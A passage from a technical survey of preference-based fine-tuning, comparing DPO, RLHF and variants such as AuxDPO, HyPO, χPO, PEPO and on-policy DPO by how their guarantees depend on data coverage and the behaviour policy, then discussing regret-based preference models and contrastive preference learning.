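Picking attributes at random is an easy way to create cycles, yet it created them for fewer than 2% of prompts, which suggests that persistent circling would be rare in practice. The simulations left out the remaining 2,455 sets, about a third of the total. These had no cycle but failed the test for strong transitivity, so they include many cases where μ could change the ranking.

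### Policy classes that are too small

The behaviour policy also matters when preferences follow Bradley–Terry perfectly but the model cannot express the policy they imply. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO in this case as a projection. The true reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for every prompt and response, and the implicit rewards the model can express form a surface of much lower dimension. DPO finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward. Distance here is the weighted sum of KL divergences in the population loss, so a behaviour policy that changes the weights can move the closest point.

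Their counterexample has one prompt, three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1).

The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform and has an average reward of 2. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. No value of θ makes both the first and second responses more likely than the third, as their rewards require, because raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

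Comparisons between the second response and either of the others push θ down, which is the right direction. Comparisons between the first and third push θ up, because the first is better than the third. If these dominate, DPO makes the best response less likely. Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β and arbitrary counts, but it also appears at β = 1 with independent draws from an ordinary-looking μ:

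| Behaviour policy μ | Share of comparisons between first and third | θ | Trained policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.475, 0.05, 0.475) | 83% | 0.38 | (0.465, 0.217, 0.318) | 1.90 |
| Uniform | 33% | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 2.17 |
| (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | 9% | −0.49 | (0.189, 0.502, 0.308) | 2.19 |

The harmful behaviour policy rarely produces the best response. With unlimited, correctly labelled data from it, DPO produces a model with a lower average reward than the starting model. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy in this class has θ of about −1 and an average reward of 2.42, well above all three. The uniform reference policy already gives every response a good chance of appearing, so coverage alone does not prevent the failure.

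### AuxDPO

The fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. To stop them from absorbing everything else too, the method requires

average over y from π_ref of δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This confines the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution, at least for small moves away from the reference policy.

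In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for the third, so the first two must have the same offset. These two responses can rise together relative to the third, which is the change that the policy can't make. The remaining difference between their rewards gives θ = −0.5/β for every μ that compares all the responses. The paper guarantees that this approaches the RLHF solution when β is large. At β = 1 the approximation is rough, since AuxDPO would give θ = −0.5 and the RLHF solution is about −1.

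AuxDPO removes the dependence on comparison counts, but it assumes that π_ref generated the responses in the dataset. Its constraint is an average over responses from π_ref, and in practice the method estimates this average from the dataset's responses. Some of the experiments train on UltraFeedback, where many of the responses came from other models.

AuxDPO nevertheless did well in those experiments. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the better of two responses a higher score on two benchmarks. They trained the models either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and IPO beat AuxDPO in one. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, before preference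 training. After training on UltraFeedback, it correctly answered 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

If limited capacity causes the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. In the reported experiments, it had a marked advantage when only the last layer, or a small adapter inside it, was trained. This supports the capacity explanation, but the experiments did not vary how often each kind of pair appeared, so they do not show how much of DPO's shortfall in a real language model comes from μ.

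### Does a separate reward model help?

Using a separate reward model does not solve the problem of annotators disagreeing. Azar and colleagues prove that, whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimiser, RLHF with that reward model and DPO have the same optimal policy, whether or not preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Both methods minimise the same loss, RLHF over scores and DPO over policies that correspond to scores. A reward model trained on the dataset that is mostly C would also score B above A, and reinforcement learning would then train the policy on those scores.

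In practice, RLHF and DPO differ in one case, when the same response in a pair always wins the comparison. Developers usually regularise reward models, so the scores stay finite where DPO's implicit rewards would keep growing. Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting makes RLHF more robust than DPO, but it only limits the size of the gaps between scores.

A reward model offers more protection against a policy class that is too small, because its scores do not have to be log-ratios of probabilities that the policy can produce. In the three-response example, a reward model that can score each response independently would learn the correct gaps from any of the three datasets, and reinforcement learning would then find the best θ. Gopalan and colleagues point out that, with an accurate reward, RLHF cannot lower the average reward below the reference policy's in any policy class. The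 reference policy is always available and incurs no penalty, so the best policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's reward. Since the penalty is never negative, the best policy's reward alone must also be at least that high.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the reward model is, and the reward model is itself a neural network of limited size. If it can't fit every pair, its errors again depend on how often μ produced each pair, and reinforcement learning will optimise a reward that contains those errors. Gopalan and colleagues compare AuxDPO only with other methods that skip the reward model, so their results do not measure how much of the problem a real reward model would avoid.

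## How much of the response space must the data cover?

In the worst case, DPO needs comparisons that cover every response that training could make likely. Its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for moving probability to a response that the behaviour policy μ never produced. RLHF needs less coverage because it applies its KL penalty to responses that the model generates during training. Later methods need even less, but their guarantees either restrict μ or contain constants far too large for a language model.

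### A response that nobody sampled

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy π_ref gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, β is 1, and the dataset only compares A with B. With unlimited labels, DPO learns that A beats B 73% of the time and makes A 2.72 times as likely as B. Many policies have this ratio, including these three:

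| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average DPO loss | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.724 | 0.266 | 0.01 | 0.582 | 0.11 |
| 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.50 | 0.582 | 1.67 |
| 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.582 | 4.50 |

All three reach the lowest possible loss, although the average reward is 1.71 for the first policy and 0.02 for the last.

The RLHF objective separates them because its KL penalty is averaged over responses sampled from π. If π gives C a probability of 0.99 and π_ref gives it 0.01, π generates C in nearly every sample, and each of those samples adds log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, to the estimated divergence. The derivation of DPO starts from the same penalty, but the DPO loss computes log(π/π_ref) only for A and B, the responses in the preference data.

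The effect of training on C depends on how the model's parameters link the responses. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on comparisons of A and B would not change C's score, and C's probability would end at about 0.009. In a language model, the same parameters produce all three responses, so an update that favours A over B can also make C more or less likely.

### Measuring coverage

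Researchers usually measure how well the data from a policy μ covers another policy π with the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where y is a response to prompt x. If the ratio is 100, π produces the response 100 times as often as μ does, so an error in that response's estimated reward has 100 times as much weight in an average over π's responses as in an average over the data.

Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant, C_glo, for every prompt, every response and every policy the model could become. Local coverage requires the same only of policies close to the reference, those with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε for some chosen ε. Single-policy coverage concerns just one policy, such as the target π*. It often takes the form of an average,

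C^π = average over y from π of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

which is 1 when π and μ are the same.

The earlier example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The strong writer's probabilities are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the weak writer's are (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), and the target's are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Both writers have a global constant of 20, because a policy could put all its probability on whichever response the writer produces one time in twenty. If only the target has to be covered, the average ratio is 1.1 for the strong writer and 9.3 for the weak one.

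Since the data consist of comparisons, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines coverage for pairs of responses by multiplying the two responses' ratios. The product can be misleading if the two responses are not drawn independently. In the earlier case where judges compare A only with B and C only with D, every product can be finite even though no label compares a response from one pair with a response from the other.

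### Why DPO needs more coverage than two-stage RLHF

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that global coverage is both necessary and sufficient for DPO to come close to the best policy. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards and μ = π_ref. They also assume that DPO has learned well where it has data, with implicit rewards that have a mean squared error of at most ε on responses from π_ref. This includes assuming that the overall level of these rewards is right, which comparisons alone cannot ensure.

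Their counterexample again has three responses, but now π_ref gives C zero probability. Suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by a small δ. The probabilities of A and B are then exp(−δ/β) times their targets, and the missing probability goes to C. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, C gets 9.5%. Any probability on C makes the KL divergence from π_ref infinite, so the value of the RLHF objective is minus infinity. IPO fails on a similar example, even when the policy exactly minimises IPO's population loss.

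A real language model gives every response some probability, so the infinity is an artefact of the example. If π_ref gave C a probability of 10⁻³⁰, moving 9.5% of the probability to C would add about 6 to the divergence and, with β = 0.1, lower the objective by about 0.6. The harm would depend mostly on how bad C is. The theorem also shows only that some policy can fit the data and still fail, and Song and colleagues do not analyse whether training would find it.

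For two-stage RLHF, Song and colleagues make the same assumption about accuracy and add that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. Since staying at π_ref costs nothing, the policy that RLHF chooses never pays a larger penalty than the most it could gain in reward, which is 2R. This means that

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

Local coverage within that distance is then enough. The shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to √ε times the local constant, rather than √ε times C_glo as for DPO. The scores must be bounded, because a reward model that gave C an unlimited score would make the policy put all its probability on C. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

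The proofs would need another factor if a policy μ other than the reference model had generated the data. The ratio π/μ equals π/π_ref times π_ref/μ, so local coverage would also depend on how well μ covers the reference model.

### Adding a penalty on the model's own responses

HyPO, a hybrid method that Song and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss and adds the missing penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). At each step the model generates some responses, which the method uses to estimate the penalty. These responses need no labels or reward model, but generating them makes training slower than with plain DPO.

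On the TL;DR summarisation task, HyPO did better than DPO with both sizes of the Pythia model tested. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 45 to 27. With 2.8 billion, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. These figures are averages over three runs. The win rates at the smaller size varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the gain there is less certain.

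Song and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of other models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarisation, so they think coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online RLHF. They suggest, among other explanations, that a separate reward model generalises better.

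### Good responses outside the dataset

Lambert observes that the probabilities of both responses in a pair often fall during DPO, which implies that other responses gain probability. Moving probability to unsampled responses is sometimes right, because some of them may be better than anything in the data.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the data cover the features but not all the responses. Three responses are described by two features, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, which gives 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two weights in the opposite order, but its conclusion requires the order used here.) The dataset compares only the first two responses. If the policy's scores are also linear in the features, the gap of 4.5 between these two fixes the gap between the second and the third at 4.5 as well. DPO therefore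 raises the probability of the third response, which nobody sampled, and lowers the probability of the other two.

One simulation with 100 responses and 16 features used 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses as training data. Both DPO and online RL made the best response more likely, although it was not among those 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely.

Without shared features, DPO cannot generalise from the responses in its data to others. When 500 responses shared no features and the data covered only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the other half regardless of quality. The loss allows this rise but doesn't explain it. If each response has its own score and all start equally likely, plain gradient descent raises one score as much as it lowers another, which can only reduce the total probability of the unsampled half. Some other detail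 of the training setup must have caused the rise.

### A penalty that tracks coverage

Even with a KL penalty on its own responses, a model can shift towards responses that the data doesn't cover. Suppose π_ref produces some response once in a million times, and π produces it 5% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.49, so a modest gain in reward can outweigh the penalty. Yet even 60,000 pairs of responses to that one prompt would probably not include the response, in which case any estimate of its reward would be a guess. The average coverage ratio C^π, which is about 2,500 here, is a much better measure of this lack of coverage.

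Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals (C^π − 1)/2 when π_ref wrote the data. They keep some KL penalty too, since a pure χ² penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and the step from policy back to reward then breaks down. Repeating DPO's derivation with the combined penalty changes one line of the loss. In place of log(π/π_ref), each term becomes

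φ(π/π_ref), where φ(z) = z + log z.

The method, called χPO, also clips the difference between the two terms. The combined penalty differs most from the KL penalty for responses that gain a lot of probability. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β), while under the combined penalty it can multiply it by at most 1 + R/β. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 485 million and 21.

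The new loss still uses only the responses in the dataset, so on its own it does not determine the probability of C in the opening example. The proof also assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V. With V = 4 in that example, the probability of C can reach about 23% under DPO's formula but only about 3% under χPO's.

The resulting guarantee covers every comparison policy π* at once. With n comparisons, probability at least 1 − δ, and β chosen to suit π*, the average reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

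V exp(2R) √( C^π* log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Since C^π is 1 for the reference policy, the trained model can't be much worse than the one it started from if n is large enough. If the developer doesn't know C^π* and so can't tune β to it, the bound grows with C^π* itself instead of its square root.

Besides the limit V, this guarantee requires that π_ref generated both responses in every pair, that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. If μ differs from π_ref, the penalty still measures distance from π_ref, but coverage depends on distance from μ.

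Earlier work had shown that coverage of a single policy can be enough. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a method that performs nearly as well as any target policy the data cover, along with lower bounds showing that this coverage is necessary. Song and colleagues point out that the method is not computationally tractable. Other researchers add a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, which is easy to compute. Huang and colleagues show that this term does not give the same protection without a convexity condition, which language models do not meet.

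### Any behaviour policy, at a price

The theory that Agarwal and colleagues develop doesn't require μ to equal π_ref. It needs two independent draws from some μ that covers the target π*, in the sense that a reward error that is small on average under μ is at most C times as large under π*. The policy must also come within ε of the lowest possible population loss. Their bound is then

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (exp(B)/2) · Cε/c.

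Here c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and B limits how extreme the policies can be, since no log-probability may exceed B/4 in absolute value.

This result applies to DPO, among other methods, which seems to conflict with the finding that DPO needs global coverage. The limit B reconciles the two by preventing any response from being arbitrarily rare under π*, so a large error on any response must show up in an average over π*. The factor exp(B) accounts for how little a rare response can contribute to that average.

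The curvature c is more favourable for IPO than for DPO, because IPO's squared loss curves equally everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between two responses grows. Its curvature falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so a DPO model can be far wrong about a large gap and barely raise its loss. In a small summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO did better than DPO, as the bound suggests. But the bound covers IPO only if one policy fits every pair under the squared loss, which is generally impossible when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

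### Avoiding over-optimisation when μ is unknown

UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities developers cannot access. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) address this case with a method called PEPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that the training loss keeps improving while the responses get worse.

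PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one small adapter (a set of added weights) on each, using a DPO loss modified slightly so that the same labels imply a somewhat smaller gap in reward. It combines the resulting policies by giving each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns, after adjusting for differences in their overall level, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response therefore becomes likely only if every policy gives it enough probability. With enough policies, at least one will probably underestimate the reward of any response that looks good because of a lucky label.

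The method never uses μ, but the guarantee still depends on it through C^π*, the average of π*/μ. With N comparisons, the shortfall from any comparison policy π*, measured by the RLHF objective, is at most of the order of

√( C^π* exp(R) |X| |A|² / N ),

up to logarithmic factors and powers of R. |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible responses. The proof covers only the tabular case, in which the policy has a separate adjustable probability for every prompt and response. Barla and colleagues name the combination of a general policy class and an unknown μ as the main open problem.

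The experiments trained policies on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs (passes over the data) and then dropped, and stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't select the best checkpoint. With two or three policies, depending on the model, PEPO's win rate levelled off without dropping. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate at the best epoch was 76.1% with PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus a fine-tuning term. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

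Barla and colleagues attribute the gap to the other two methods losing their guarantees, because π_ref did not generate the UltraFeedback responses. They tested this by varying μ, but only in a small synthetic problem, where the gap narrowed when μ equalled π_ref. The language-model results could also reflect the general benefit of combining several models. A practical drawback of PEPO is that it outputs a rule for combining several policies, not one trained model, so it suits the last stage of training but not an intermediate one.

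### Data that improve from round to round

All the methods so far use a fixed dataset, except that HyPO also uses unlabelled samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the current model writes each new batch of responses and a judge labels them. The reference policy stays fixed, so under Bradley–Terry the target π* does too.

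In the opening example, if the first round pushed C to 99%, the new pairs sampled from the model would correct the error. The model would write C nearly every time, but about 20 of every 1,000 new pairs would compare C with A or B and show that C is worse.

The theory covers policies of the form π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)), normalised to sum to 1, where φ is a vector of d features of a response and θ is their weights. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the features vary under one policy compared with another. C(r) is the worst coverage of the target policy π* by any policy whose weights are within distance r of the target weights, and it is at most exp(2r). If a round starts at distance r and uses n comparisons, the squared distance after the round is at most proportional to C(r)/n. A policy closer to the target therefore produces better data, which bring the next policy closer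 still.

For example, if C(r) = exp(2r), r starts at 3 and the squared distance after each round is C(r)/400, the distance falls to 1.0, then 0.14, then 0.06. Three batches of the same size from the initial policy would reduce it only to 0.58, because coverage would stay at exp(6), or about 400.

In general, if the starting distance is at most R, any method that uses a fixed dataset from the initial policy needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to get within ε of the target. Kim and colleagues note that the same bound applies to data from another language model, with that model's coverage in place of the initial policy's. On-policy DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds and, ignoring further logarithmic factors, a total number of comparisons on the order of the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε). The coverage term C(R) no longer multiplies 1/ε², but it remains because the first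 batch still has to come from the initial policy and must be large enough to provide some information about the target.

They also show that with a well-chosen fixed source, the bound no longer depends on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a distribution designed to spread its samples over the feature space. Two rounds are enough. Constructing this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, so the result is hard to use with a language model.

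In their summarisation experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses per prompt and a larger reward model labelled them. The model trained with on-policy DPO improved steadily over five rounds. The baseline made five passes over the first round's data and began to get worse after the first pass. This supports the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, since the on-policy model was also trained on five times as many labelled comparisons.

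Llama 3 8B Instruct showed the same pattern on prompts from UltraFeedback. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three epochs of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%.

### How large the constants are

The guarantees differ in what they assume about μ and in which factor makes them hard to apply:

| Method | Assumption about μ | What μ must cover | Factor that grows too large |
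|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Equals π_ref | Every policy | C_glo |
| Two-stage RLHF | Equals π_ref | Policies near π_ref | Local coverage constant |
| χPO | Equals π_ref | The comparison policy | exp(2R) and log \|Π\| |
| DPO and IPO with bounded log-probabilities | Any μ | The target π* | exp(B) |
| PEPO | Any μ, known or not | The comparison policy | \|X\| \|A\|² |
| On-policy DPO | The current model | The target π* | exp(4βR), d and C(R) |

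Global coverage is impractical for text if the model could learn to write any response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The least likely has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ under π_ref, so C_glo is at least 10⁴⁷⁰. Local coverage barely helps if the definition includes every policy near π_ref. Even if π_ref is uniform, a policy with a divergence of 20 from it could give one response a probability of nearly 2%, so the constant is still about 10⁴⁶⁸. The ratio for RLHF's optimal policy is much smaller, at most exp(2R/β), or about 485 million when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

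The other bounds are also far from usable as numbers:

- For χPO, counting every setting of 8 billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy makes log |Π| about 90 billion, and UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts.
- In the bound with exp(B), a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token requires B to be at least 800, and exp(800) is about 10³⁴⁷.
- For PEPO, a single prompt with 250 possible responses already gives |A|² = 62,500.
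- For on-policy DPO with only ten features and βR = 1, halving the distance to the target each round takes more than a million comparisons per round, multiplied by C(R).

The exponential dependence on the reward range comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If one response beats another 99.9% of the time, a few hundred labels are hardly enough to tell a reward gap of 7 from a gap of 10. The factor exp(2R), where R is the reward range, is about 7 when R = 1 and about 22,000 when R = 5.

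Some of the results are informative without these constants. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β is 20, which is similar in scale to the values Song and colleagues measured. χPO's target can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, however many responses there are. The counterexamples apply to any model flexible enough to change the probability of an unsampled response independently of the sampled ones.

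Language models are less flexible than that, which is probably why DPO works as well as it does on so few comparisons. The data can cover features well even when it covers individual responses very poorly, as in the example where comparing two responses determined the reward of a third. But a language model learns its own features, and they change during training, so a developer can't work out how well the data covers them from a list of the models that generated it.

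## What does a regret-based derivation assume about who produced the data?

A regret-based derivation makes no assumption about which policy wrote the responses. It assumes that the judge scores each step as if an optimal policy would take over afterwards. For complete responses to the same prompt, this leads to the same loss as the reward-model derivation, so it adds no requirement on the behaviour policy μ for ordinary DPO. The two derivations differ when judges compare unfinished responses or when chance affects the outcome.

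### Two ways to judge an unfinished attempt

Most work on regret concerns robots and games, where a judge often sees only a clip of behaviour. Such a clip, called a segment, is a sequence of states and actions. The usual assumption is that judges compare segments by partial return, the sum of the rewards r within each segment:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ( sum of r over segment 1 − sum of r over segment 2 ).

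Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose replacing each reward with the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

Here V*(s) is the value of state s under the optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state and following the optimal policy afterwards. The advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse action. Knox and colleagues use "regret" for the negative of the sum of these advantages, whereas a later definition is based on following μ instead of the optimal policy after the action.

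Suppose a robot in a long corridor has six moves to reach a charging point four steps to its right. It earns 3 points for reaching the charging point, and nothing else earns or loses points. In one clip the robot takes two steps right, and in another it takes two steps left. Neither clip contains any reward, so the partial-return model gives each an equal chance of being preferred. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Contrastive Preference Learning* to argue that partial return misses something judges care about.

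Optimal advantages do distinguish the clips. After two steps right, the robot can still arrive in time, so both moves have an advantage of 0. The first step left also has an advantage of 0, because the robot is then five steps away with five moves left. The second step left has an advantage of −3, because the robot is then six steps away with four moves left and can no longer earn the 3 points. Under the optimal-advantage model, a judge prefers the first clip with probability σ(3), or about 0.95.

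### What preferences can reveal, and how people judge

Knox and colleagues compare the two models in theory before testing them on people. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the judge's. The optimal-advantage model is identifiable because a segment made up of optimal actions scores 0 and any other segment scores less, so the top-ranked segments show the best actions in every state. This result requires data that include every segment of a given length, so it does not cover actions that μ never takes.

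The partial-return model can fail this test in three situations, even with the same unlimited data:

- **Judges never make mistakes.** Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. Judges rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11 points. The risk is only worth taking for 11. Judges who sometimes chose the lower reward would reveal the size of the prize through how often they did so.
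- **Attempts can vary in length.** Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparison between two segments of equal length. But changing −1 per step to +1 turns a task of reaching the goal quickly into one of avoiding it.
- **Each segment is a single step.** The labels then contain no information about the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts, although the best policy may depend on it.

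For the human study, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and an ordinary move cost one or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed participants who seemed inattentive or had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

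The optimal-advantage model predicted these preferences better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for optimal advantage, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which the partial-return model can't explain.

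Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the human labels. With small training sets, the optimal-advantage model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With large ones, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the optimal-advantage model usually did slightly better.

The van always went where the driver steered it, so the study could not show whether people judge a decision by its quality or by the outcome it happens to produce. Participants had also learned exactly what each event was worth, which text annotators usually haven't.

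How people judge depends partly on what the developer shows and tells them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that showing people each segment's partial return or regret moved their choices towards the measure shown. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures had a similar effect when they judged the same task. When the researchers taught people in one game and tested them in another, the lesson on partial return still influenced their choices but the lesson on regret did not, perhaps because the regret lesson had tired them out. Judging by optimal advantage is hard because the judge must know what the best policy would do.

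### Mistaking advantage for reward

If judges compare optimal advantages but a developer assumes they compare partial returns, the function the developer fits estimates the optimal advantage A*, not the reward r. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the mistake is harmless if the estimate is exact. The best action in each state then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so maximising the total leads to the same behaviour as maximising the true reward. Reinforcement learning is also unnecessary, because the action with the highest immediate score is the best one.

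Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the fitted function, so an inexact estimate may score the best action in a state above or below 0. If some loop of moves has a positive total score, a policy that treats the scores as rewards can repeat it forever without finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will try to end the task even when it should continue.

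Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. They compared a policy that treated the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two policies performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loops predicted which did better. When the training segments also included steps from after the task ended, the best score in each state moved closer to 0, which reduced the problem.

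The same paper reinterprets RLHF for chatbots. Each reply is one action in a conversation that may continue, but developers usually train the model to give the highest-scoring reply without considering later turns. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward for that reply alone, but correct if the score is an optimal advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

The talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* presents the hypothesis that RLHF works because annotators judge by regret and engineers unknowingly apply the matching decision rule. The 2023 paper's experiments used simulated judges in grid worlds, so they do not show that annotators judge chatbots this way.

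### From optimal advantage to a loss like DPO's

Hejna and colleagues use the optimal-advantage model to train a policy directly. Their method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The quantity to maximise is the expected total, over all steps, of

r(s, a) − β log π(a|s).

The weight β, which Hejna and colleagues write as α, sets the size of the bonus. If the number of steps is fixed, this is the RLHF objective with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant.

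Consider the choice of action in one state, and let the optimal policy follow afterwards. Action a is then worth Q*(s, a), which now includes future bonuses. The best probabilities maximise

Σ π(a|s) [ Q*(s, a) − β log π(a|s) ],

where the sum runs over all actions. This has the same form as the problem at the start of the DPO derivation, with Q* in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form too:

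π*(a|s) = exp( Q*(s, a)/β ) / Σ exp( Q*(s, b)/β ),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Putting π* back into the objective gives its maximum, V*(s) = β log Σ exp( Q*(s, b)/β ). Taking the logarithm of π* then gives

β log π*(a|s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a).

The log-probabilities of the optimal policy are therefore the optimal advantages divided by β. These advantages differ slightly from those in the corridor example. When there is more than one action to choose from, the bonus raises V* above the value of any single action, so even the best action has a negative advantage.

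CPL puts the trained policy in place of π* and makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Without discounting, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · sum of log π(a|s) over the preferred segment − β · sum of log π(a|s) over the other ).

If the objective has a KL penalty towards π_ref instead of the entropy bonus, each log π becomes log(π/π_ref). When the segments are complete responses to the same prompt, the resulting loss is exactly the DPO loss.

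The policy's probabilities must sum to 1 in every state, which fixes the level that Knox and colleagues found to be arbitrary. Hejna and colleagues prove that the scores β log π are always the optimal advantages for some reward function. They also prove that CPL recovers π* from unlimited labels on all possible segments, if the judges follow the optimal-advantage model.

With limited data, CPL has the same coverage problem as DPO, since its loss doesn't directly penalise moving probability to actions outside the dataset. To counter this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments equally then lowers the loss, so training favours the kinds of action that μ took, although the loss still doesn't contain μ's probabilities.

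Hejna and colleagues call CPL fully off-policy. They tested it on data from policies that succeeded about half the time at six simulated robot tasks. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL outperformed earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the robot's position and surroundings were given as numbers. With camera images as input, it performed about as well as the main reward-learning baseline on most tasks.

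The labels in these tests came from the advantages of an expert policy, so the simulated judge met CPL's assumption by design. With human labels, CPL outscored the reward-learning baseline on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot (109 to 89) but scored lower on one from a walking robot (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the walking dataset don't follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

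### Who continues after the clip ends

The behaviour policy determines which segments the judge sees, but it does not affect their optimal advantages. Q*(s, a) is the reward for one action plus the value of following the optimal policy afterwards, even if the policy that produced the segment would have done much worse.

Suppose the corridor clips came from a robot that steps left or right at random. A judge who knew this might expect it to keep moving at random, and would then value each position by the robot's actual chance of reaching the charging point. The table compares each move's advantage under the two expectations, leaving out the entropy bonus.

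| Move | If the optimal policy continues | If the random robot continues |
|---|---|---|
| First step right | 0 | 0.28 |
| Second step right | 0 | 0.47 |
| First step left | 0 | −0.28 |
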